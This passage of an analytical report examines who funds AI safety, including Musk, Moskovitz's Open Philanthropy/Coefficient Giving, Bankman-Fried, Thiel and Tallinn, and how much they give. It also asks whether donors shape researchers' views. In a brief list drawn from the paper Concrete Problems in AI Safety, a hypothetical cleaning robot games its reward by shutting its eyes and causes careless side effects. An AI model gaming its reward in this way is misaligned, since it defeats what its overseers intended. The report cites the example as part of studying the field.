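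According to a court order on FindLaw, Musk gave to OpenAI through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity once it had charitable status. Vanguard and Fidelity had told him that they would own the money, but neither side in the lawsuit pointed to an instance in which a fund had failed to pass it on to OpenAI when told to. A reporter who used only tax returns would have found two large fund sponsors giving to OpenAI and no sign of Musk.

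OpenAI's lawyers tried to use this against him in OpenAI (2025), a motion to end the case without a trial. They argued that he had no standing to sue for breach of charitable trust because he "did not make the cash donations". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, finding that using an intermediary did not take away his right to sue.

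Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. None of the other four has claimed so publicly that his money came with conditions. If Musk did set those conditions, they were weak. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were already worried that they would need far more capital than donors could supply. They set up a for-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

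In May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Musk had provided much of OpenAI's early funding, but he could not keep it a nonprofit or get his money back.

### Dustin Moskovitz

Moskovitz has put far more into AI safety than Thiel or Musk has, and for longer. Almost all of it has gone through Open Philanthropy and its sister foundation, Good Ventures. The grants that come up most often in this dispute give a rough chronology:

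| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for the Musk research round | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | MIRI, over three years | $3.75 million |
| 2017–2020 | Future of Life Institute, in yearly grants | $0.6 million |
| 2019 | MIRI, over two years | $2.1 million |
| 2019–2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $97 million |
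| 2020 | MIRI, over two years | $7.7 million |
| 2023 | RAND | $16 million |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million |
| 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million |

The three Washington organisations, CSET, RAND and Horizon, got about $127 million between them, eight times what MIRI has had from Open Philanthropy since 2016. Some of CSET's and RAND's money paid for work on China and on technologies other than AI, but without it the three would still have received more than MIRI. This suggests that Moskovitz's influence lies more with policy experts in Washington than with Yudkowsky.

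The $30 million for OpenAI was nearly twice MIRI's total. It came in the year when, according to OpenAI, Musk's direct donations stopped, though that may be a coincidence. Two of the five men had thus each given tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI while it was still a charity. These gifts are hard to classify because OpenAI did safety research and was also trying to build the most powerful AI in the world. Leaving OpenAI out of a total for "AI safety" would exclude most of Musk's giving.

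Open Philanthropy was slow to trust MIRI, and said it made the 2016 grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research". A year later it gave seven and a half times as much. By then it had received a very positive review of one of MIRI's papers from an outside machine-learning expert. It had also made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an outsized endorsement. From 2019 a separate committee decided the amounts.

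Some of this money came from Ben Delo, one of the two extra cryptocurrency donors in Gebru's essay, who supplied $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to MIRI through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The press tends to treat Open Philanthropy's grants as Moskovitz's own, which slightly overstates his part.

The total depends on what counts as AI safety. The Washington Post put it at nearly half a billion dollars over eight years, including some broader work. Longterm Wiki, which lists the grantmaker under its new name, Coefficient Giving, puts it at only $336 million out of more than $4 billion in grants since 2014. That figure is lower despite covering more years, which could be due to a narrower definition or an error in the machine-written page. By either figure, AI safety accounts for well under a fifth of the grantmaker's giving.

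Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic in early 2021 is separate from these grants.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried gave to AI safety for the shortest time of the five. MIRI lists Alameda Research, the trading firm he founded before FTX, as a past donor that has given less than $500 since April 2021. Nearly all of the $132,226 Alameda gave MIRI must therefore have arrived before the FTX Future Fund existed.

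The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had closed by November. Its departing directors did not expect it to honour most of its grants, so it must have paid out less than the $160 million it had pledged, and perhaps much less. The New York Times found roughly $30 million for AI groups other than Anthropic, but that total includes money promised as well as money given.

FTX's collapse affected gifts, promises and investments differently. Suppose the fund had promised a small nonprofit $400,000 and paid half. The nonprofit would lose the remaining $200,000, which it may already have budgeted for salaries. It might also have to return the first $200,000, because the people running the bankruptcy sought to recover donations to repay FTX's creditors. Anthropic had sold shares for its $500 million. The bankruptcy estate still had those shares and could use them to repay creditors, and Anthropic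 had no comparable reason to expect that it would have to return the money.

This is why the fear of repayment that some grantees described to the Times was reasonable even for groups that had done nothing wrong.

### Did the five ever act together?

The 2015 research round is the closest the five men came to a joint project. Musk and Moskovitz both paid for it, and Tallinn sat on the board of the institute that ran it. A critic could fairly call this a small circle, since some of the money went to CSER, which Tallinn had co-founded and Musk advised, and some to MIRI, which Thiel and Tallinn had supported for years.

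The choice of winners was less of a circle. A panel of reviewers assessed the applications, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged on quality without favouring people already in the field. Open Philanthropy was praising a project it had funded, but it also complained publicly that the Future of Life Institute had given too rosy an impression of the first-round proposals. It decided to contribute only after months of working with the institute's staff, once it was clear that Musk's $6 million would fall short. Its account describes no joint plan with Musk.

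The same few people do keep turning up. In 2011 Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, corresponded about whether the Singularity Institute's work was any good. Dario Amodei joined their first phone call. In 2015 Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on the research round. He later co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all invested in it. Luke Muehlhauser left his job as head of MIRI to join Open Philanthropy in 2015, the year before it first gave MIRI a grant.

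These ties show that the donors and their advisers knew one another and heard many of the same arguments, but not that they agreed. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, while Thiel and Tallinn were funding it. Musk sued OpenAI, and Thiel now compares people whose work the others funded to servants of the Antichrist. The five also never all gave at the same time, because Thiel had stopped years before Bankman-Fried started the Future Fund.

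| Donor | Gifts paid or promised | Shares in AI companies | Period of giving | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | $1.6 million to MIRI | Early AI investments, amounts unknown | 2005–2015 | Building a friendly AI, later research on safety |
| Tallinn | $1.6 million to MIRI, or up to $5 million with the fund's grants; perhaps over $150 million in all | Anthropic, as leader of a $124 million round | 2010 onwards | Safety research and institutes he co-founded |
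| Musk | $10 million for research; $4 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which may overlap; $38–44 million to OpenAI | His own company, xAI | 2015–2021 | Academic research and a nonprofit AI lab |
| Moskovitz | Roughly $340–500 million, depending on definition and years | Anthropic, amount unknown | 2015 onwards | Policy experts, research groups and OpenAI |
| Bankman-Fried | About $30 million to AI groups, some of it never paid | $500 million in Anthropic | By 2021 to November 2022 | Many small grants and one very large investment |

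## Did billionaires create the field, and how much of its money is theirs?

Peter Thiel, the oldest of the five donors, was born in 1967. By then two well-known scientists had published the central worry of AI safety. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for people to step in once they had started. He thought anyone building such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, a concern researchers now call the alignment problem.

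The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could do the same, until people were left far behind. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

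For decades hardly anyone had a job working on AI safety. That began to change in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute now called MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses were its first backers, and they were funding it more than five years before Thiel made his first offer. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's philanthropy, Campos and Schiff describe a modest start with a small group of private donors.

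They say that in 2005 the institute turned from building advanced AI to countering its dangers. Thiel did not make his first offer until that December, which was probably too late to have caused the change.

The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. According to Campos and Schiff, people at these two institutes wrote most of the influential early articles. They also popularised terms that researchers still use, such as "corrigibility", which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on more than a decade of conversation with Yudkowsky's circle on mailing lists, which cost almost nothing to run.

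The claim that billionaires created the field is false if it means that they invented the worry or opened the first institute. It is more accurate if "the field" means a few hundred people with salaries, because those salaries came later and mostly from large gifts.

### What the large gifts built

The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which reports rapid growth since Bostrom's book. Campos and Schiff treat 2015, when Musk funded his research programme, as the turning point. They also say he donated $1 billion to OpenAI alongside Thiel and others, but that is roughly what the founding group publicly pledged, and Musk himself paid no more than about $44 million.

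Open Philanthropy became more important over time. By 2023 it had given the field $330 million, and Campos and Schiff think the effect of this funding is difficult to overstate. The money paid to train young researchers, run conferences, support professors and open new organisations.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) gives examples of what Open Philanthropy has funded. In 2021 it made a five-year grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. It also supported SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In summer 2023 the programme had 460 applicants and took about 60, at a cost of less than $1 million. Open Philanthropy also provided about 40% of the money the Long-Term Future Fund received in 2022. That fund supported people working alone, and its median safety grant was $25,000.

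AI safety had no degree courses or established departments when the big donors arrived. As Campos and Schiff explain, funders had to back people without the usual credentials, and researchers shared much of their work on forums without formal peer review. The donors' staff therefore judged who was competent, a job that universities do in older subjects. This gave them more say over who became an AI safety researcher than a cancer charity has over who becomes an oncologist, since the charity can rely on medical schools to make that judgment.

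Universities contributed, but McAleese was "pretty sure" that most academic safety groups got their money from effective altruist funders. His best guess for other academic funding was about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million depending on how many researchers outside the movement he counted.

### Safety work on a company salary

Some of the most influential research came from people whose salaries none of the five was paying. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when three of the six, including Amodei, worked at Google. They discussed what could go wrong with an ordinary cleaning robot:

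- It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer.
- If it earns points for seeing no mess, it might learn to shut its eyes.
- It might need more checking than its owner has time for.
- It might experiment with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could test all of these on existing systems without settling whether superintelligence was coming. Campos and Schiff count the paper among the work that brought safety into mainstream academia. McAleese credits the companies with other important advances, including OpenAI's training of models on human judgments of their answers and Anthropic's research into what happens inside a model.

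Even here, billionaires' money is hard to separate from other funding. Christiano had led a project in Musk's research programme the year before, and OpenAI relied on donations, including some from Musk and later Moskovitz. Google's salaries, at least, did not come from any of these donors.

### Estimates of what the field spends

McAleese collected the earlier estimates and made his own, which he updated in January 2025. He counted research on reducing risks from advanced AI and excluded work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. He mainly added up the grants listed in the largest funders' public databases.

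The most recent figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps up to date for people seeking funding. It lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The totals for those years in the table below are sums of its rows.

| Estimate | Year covered | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2017 | $9 million | The whole field |
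| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruists' spending only |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce risks from AI |
| McAleese | 2024 | $111 million | Main grantmakers, plus some government and company grants |
| Manifund | 2025 | About $566 million | Grantmakers' giving to AI safety |
| Manifund | 2026, expected | About $1.85 billion | The same, with several new funders |

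Spending has grown a lot, but not fivefold between 2024 and 2025. McAleese found $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says it committed $168 million in 2024. That figure covers security and "fieldbuilding" as well as technical research, and may include money to be paid over several years. Coefficient's public database also has gaps, such as a missing $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which Manifund noticed because Coefficient had announced the grant.

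Some of the funders Manifund lists give money to each other, so its figures overlap a little. Its $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient puts its AI safety commitments that year at $351 million.

Neither McAleese's $111 million nor Manifund's totals include what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. McAleese estimated that spending separately, for 2023. He guessed the size of each team, for example 5 to 20 people at DeepMind and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. He multiplied the team size by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. For four companies he got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

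### Open Philanthropy's share, worked out twice

The year 2024 has the most complete figures. On McAleese's numbers, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of $111.2 million, or 57%. But McAleese had included three kinds of money that didn't come from charitable donors:

- $10 million from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency
- $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI
- $3 million from the AI Safety Fund, which the leading AI companies set up

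Without them the total is $88.3 million, and Open Philanthropy provided 72% of it. This is the best available measure for independent nonprofits, although some of the money went to university researchers.

Including everyone else means putting back the $22.9 million and adding $32 million for company safety teams. Spending by government institutes is harder to estimate. Britain announced £100 million, about $127 million, for its AI taskforce in 2023, but it was unclear how many years that would cover. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated $20 million for 2024. With that figure, the total comes to $163 million and Open Philanthropy's share falls to 39%. Using McAleese's highest estimate for the companies and counting all £100 million in one year would cut that share to 22%.

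The result also depends on whose grant figures one believes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn does much of his giving, reports $41 million for 2024, while McAleese counted $13.2 million of it as AI safety. In 2025 about 86% of the fund's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, whose author sorted the recipients by looking at their websites. If the same was true in 2024, the fund gave AI about $35 million. Here is the calculation with both sets of figures:

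| Who is counted | McAleese's grant figures | The two funders' own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable funders only | $63.6 million of $88 million (72%) | $168 million of $215 million (78%) |
| Plus companies and governments | $63.6 million of $163 million (39%) | $168 million of $290 million (58%) |

A reporter could therefore defend saying that one couple's grantmaker supplied about four fifths of AI safety funding in 2024, or that it supplied about two fifths.

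The high figure is the right one for judging most of the press stories, which were about nonprofits, campus groups and think tanks that present themselves as independent. Google's safety engineers would keep their jobs if Moskovitz stopped giving, but that wouldn't help a Berkeley nonprofit pay its staff. The low figure is better for judging whether AI safety research would survive without him. It would, though a lot more of it would happen inside the companies that sell AI.

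Some government funding also includes the donors' money. The National Science Foundation's programme was to spend $20 million over two years, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy.

### The share in 2025 and 2026

By Manifund's count, Coefficient provided 72% of grantmakers' AI safety money in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, even though it plans to give far more than before, because other funders are growing faster. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million, up from nothing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct $200 million, up from $60 million. Some of these forecasts are shaky. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that covers safety.

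Nobody has a good recent figure for the companies' safety staff. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) estimated that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If the plane has 300 seats and each person costs $600,000 a year, McAleese's old figure for Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies would be spending $180 million a year, and Coefficient's share for 2025 would fall from 72% to 55%. The true cost is probably higher because salaries have risen and experiments on large models need a lot of computing.

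Coefficient's recent growth also makes the older totals for Moskovitz obsolete. The Washington Post's "nearly half a billion dollars" was a figure for 2023. Longterm Wiki probably copied an old number, because its $336 million exactly matches McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from when Open Philanthropy had given $2.8 billion to all causes. Adding Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 to the $330 million in Campos and Schiff gives about $850 million by the end of 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year, which would be more than in all its previous years combined.

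According to Fortune (2025), the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin had together spent more than $1 billion. That figure was plausible at the time but is now much too low.

Coefficient now makes these decisions quickly and with few people. A typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. It is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Organisations of that size would find it very hard to replace Coefficient.

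### Who is behind the other funders?

Some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient says these donors provided over $200 million that year, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. If they funded the same proportion of its AI safety grants, about a fifth of that money came from them, which would lower the couple's share of the 2025 total from 72% to about 58%.

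However, many of the alternative funders are also very rich people, sometimes the same ones. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, with Moskovitz contributing $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Both men are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme expected to give out about $45 million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years.

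An organisation with many funders can therefore still depend on a few fortunes. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI names five main supporters for 2025 and calls them diverse. They are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI companies' AI Safety Fund, and CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely in its early years. These five protect FAR.AI better than a single funder would, but not as well as five independent ones.

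The Astralis Foundation is an exception. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, says none dominates, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It expected to provide about $100 million in 2026.

Small donors provide very little of the field's money. McAleese estimated that members of Giving What We Can gave AI safety about $1 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which got about half its money in 2022 from direct donations, used to give out $5–6 million a year. Its public records show only $1.2 million for 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was closing, and a successor fund has since opened. The outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over some kinds of grant, rather than to a lack of donors.

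The evidence that the field depends on rich people in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends on the five. Thiel and Bankman-Fried no longer fund it, and Manifund's list shows no giving by Musk. The field now depends most on Moskovitz, then on Tallinn and a growing number of wealthy people few newspaper readers have heard of.

FTX's collapse was a partial test of what happens when a donor disappears. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, close to what The New York Times found. That money was a large part of the field's budget at the time. Individual groups suffered, but by 2024 the main funders were giving more than twice what effective altruists had spent on AI safety in 2019. The field survived losing one billionaire while two others were still giving. Coefficient's departure would be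 much harder to absorb, because the next largest funder on Manifund's list gave about a seventh as much in 2025.

### Money from the AI companies' owners

A new group of donors may soon give far more than the five. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In the Axios report *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Bradley Olson (2026) expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

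TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the most common projection to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. Most of that would go to health, poverty and other causes, but if AI safety got 5%, it would receive $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give it in 2026.

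Such an inflow would weaken the claim that AI safety depends on a few billionaires' money, but the field would then depend on the AI industry instead. TNW points out that if AI shares crashed, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would shrink too. Chen asked people who know the field's finances how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher.

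Coefficient is already planning for the new money. It is spending so fast in 2026 partly because organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use larger gifts well. If the money comes late or not at all, some of them will have grown to a size that only Coefficient can support.

### Who pays for AI ethics?

Rich people's fortunes also fund part of AI ethics. The Ford Foundation's money came from cars and the MacArthur Foundation's from insurance, while the Omidyar Network spends the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay. Timnit Gebru opened a research centre, the DAIR Institute, in December 2021, a year before her essay in Wired. It started with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur, George Soros's Open Society Foundations and others.

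This doesn't refute her essay, which was mainly about what the money on the other side had done. But taking a billionaire's money can't by itself discredit a field, because it would then discredit both. An endowment also differs from a living donor. Henry Ford and John D. MacArthur are long dead and can't tell their foundations' staff what to think about AI, though the trustees and programme officers have opinions of their own.

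AI ethics seems to receive less money than AI safety. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture, so only some of the money will go to AI ethics in the sense used here. Even the full amount would be $100 million a year, about a quarter of Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025.

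Total funding for AI ethics would be harder to calculate than total funding for AI safety. Campos and Schiff describe a subject spread over philosophy, law-making, sociology, computer science and many new jobs in companies and government. Universities pay many of the people who work on it as ordinary lecturers, and no grant database lists them.

Technology companies also fund academics, so a professor who turned down Moskovitz's money might still receive funding from a company such as Google. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had taken money from big technology companies. The same was true of those who had published on AI ethics.

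AI ethics has reached government despite having less money. Campos and Schiff credit it with "unusual success" for a new subject, since government documents on AI strategy overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics. Its funding also looks less concentrated. An ethics group that loses the support of one member of Humanity AI can try the other nine. If a safety group loses Coefficient's support, the next largest funder on Manifund's list for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, which offers no way to apply for AI safety grants.

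## Do people in AI safety share their funders' views?

AI safety researchers can depend on a donor's money without sharing his opinions, though that dependence can lead them to agree with him. The press investigations found no grant agreement that required researchers to reach particular conclusions. The claim that money determines the field's views therefore rests mostly on forms of influence that don't involve explicit instructions.

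### Influence without orders

The simplest way funders can shape the views held in a field is by choosing whom to pay. Suppose 100 people want to work on AI safety, and half of them think AI could well cause human extinction. A donor who agrees with that half funds 20 of them and 5 of the others. Four fifths of the people with salaries now share the donor's view, even though nobody has changed their mind.

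Open Philanthropy does fund some people who aren't worried about an AI catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI policy grants, wrote in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a risk of global catastrophe at all. This is the funder's own account, and it's impossible to tell how balanced the selection was without knowing how many grantees agreed with it.

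Donors also choose which questions to pay for, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post that tracks 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, suggests their influence over research is limited. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants. The number of papers on it rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. However, the grant figure leaves out what companies such as Anthropic, a leader in the subject, pay their own staff.

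By contrast, according to the post, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, long MIRI's speciality, stopped convincing donors once large language models became the obvious route to powerful AI. That fits with donors choosing the research questions, but researchers also had a good reason of their own to switch, because they now had real models to experiment on.

The clearest example of donors' preferences affecting funding comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could have moral standing, but the foundation did not plan to fund that. It also felt it was the wrong funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Muehlhauser said other donors would fund good conservative proposals, but there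 were too few of them. In October 2025 the foundation said it was open to funding work on AI's moral standing and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work. For more than a year, the couple's preferences had limited what Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, could easily support.

Donors can also shape views gradually, through training. Newcomers learn what counts as a sensible question from the people who teach them, and in AI safety the donors pay for many of the courses, fellowships and student groups. Someone who has spent a summer on a funded fellowship may know a lot about runaway AI and very little about biased hiring software. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at UCLA, also worries about newsrooms. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropies pay to place journalist fellows at major outlets, and that some fellows arrive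 with the safety field's assumptions.

### Grantees who keep quiet

Self-censorship is the hardest of these influences to detect because it consists of what people decided not to write. The best-known account comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a critique of existential risk research in 2021. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, and some people tried to stop the paper's publication.

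Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry and would be excited to fund serious criticism. But people who fear a donor may stay silent even when the donor would have welcomed their criticism.

In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka, of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around late 2023. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be *obviously* harmless to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions.

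Habryka is not a neutral source, because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programmes. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided", and Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written reply. Moskovitz had already objected to the talk of reputation, writing that his energy, attention and political influence were also limited, and that he could not separate himself from responsibility for what his grantees did.

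Still, he seems to have conceded part of the point. In a forum exchange with Habryka, a commenter now shown as anonymous, but evidently Moskovitz, accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This isn't independent confirmation, because he was relying on Habryka's impression of how people at Open Philanthropy felt. The exchange also didn't concern anyone's findings about AI. But it does make it harder to dismiss the idea that people close to the funding are careful about what they say.

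Habryka also guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz lowers a group's chance of a grant. Losing a grant after criticising a funder would not be strong evidence for that, because Good Ventures was withdrawing from whole funding areas at the time, including some where nobody had attacked it.

### Ahmed's case for a shared culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), makes the best academic case that the field's money and beliefs are linked. It studies how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future merged into one "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

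Ahmed has said that she and four colleagues at Princeton started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and looked at who did this work. They then analysed four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- safety research itself
- competitions with cash prizes

They found that these reinforce one another. To show how, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. The student chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job building language models at a tech company, and reads forum papers about safety after work. Nobody orders the student to do any of this, and only later does the student realise that the same community has shaped all of these decisions and is also shaping what journalists and policymakers think.

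This is a convincing description of how a view can spread, and it explains why money could matter so much, since without donors there would be fewer groups, prizes and jobs along the way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too.

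But the study can't show how much of the belief came from the money. Ahmed and her colleagues began with one donor's grants, which identify people the donor paid but reveal little about what those people would have thought without the money. They also did not compare the field with another young science, where students may well read the same few books and take jobs with their teachers' friends.

Ahmed has since worked on a separate interview study, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk on the study's preliminary findings. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, she said that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that some were neither effective altruists nor believers in the movement's long-term philosophy. She also said that many sceptics on the community's fringes suddenly became very concerned after they saw ChatGPT. Ahmed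 regards the release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt, and she once held a position at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big AI companies. Because she is unsympathetic, her remark is useful evidence that something other than grants was changing minds.

### What the papers are about

If donors direct the field, its papers should mostly deal with what worries the donors. Whether they do depends on which papers one reads.

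For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found through 11 influential works, narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383, and sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can cause errors such as misreading a slightly corrupted image. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour" and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer.

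The review is good evidence against the claim that all research on safe AI is about doomsday, but weaker evidence against the claim about donors. An engineer who writes about "robust" image recognition may never have heard of Open Philanthropy. The people Open Philanthropy funds often publish on forums and in preprints, which the review mostly left out. The review's search also ended on 1 November 2023. Its main funder was Schmidt Sciences, a billionaire's philanthropy, though the review argues against defining the field by existential risk.

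Silva and Oduro (2026) defined safety more narrowly in *Whose Safety?* and got quite different results. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, counting work as safety only if it concerned highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Such papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Of these safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

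These numbers support the critics' case better, since attention at the conferences moved towards the subjects that safety donors fund. Silva and Oduro attribute the field's influence partly to money, but their count doesn't test that. Companies may be as important as donors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate labs dominate the citations in safety and reliability research, and companies have their own reasons to study how a powerful model might misbehave.

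*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines who works with whom in the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to narrow about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. An author in one field could reach 16.9% of authors in the other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

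So the two groups do keep apart, but some of the results are less dramatic than they sound. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. With shuffled labels, though, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of it comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, which is normal. Just over half of the authors in the network also had work that matched keywords from both fields.

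They acknowledge that a sample of conference papers leaves out journal articles and many influential preprints, and that researchers can read each other's work without writing together. A more serious problem for judging the donors is that the network doesn't show why two researchers avoid each other. It would look the same whether the reason was method, politics or dislike.

Testing the donors' influence would require matching papers to the grants that funded them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) did something like this for industry and found that papers with Big Tech funding were more insular. A similar comparison for Open Philanthropy's grantees would be more useful than another map of the two camps.

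### Halting AI or building it carefully

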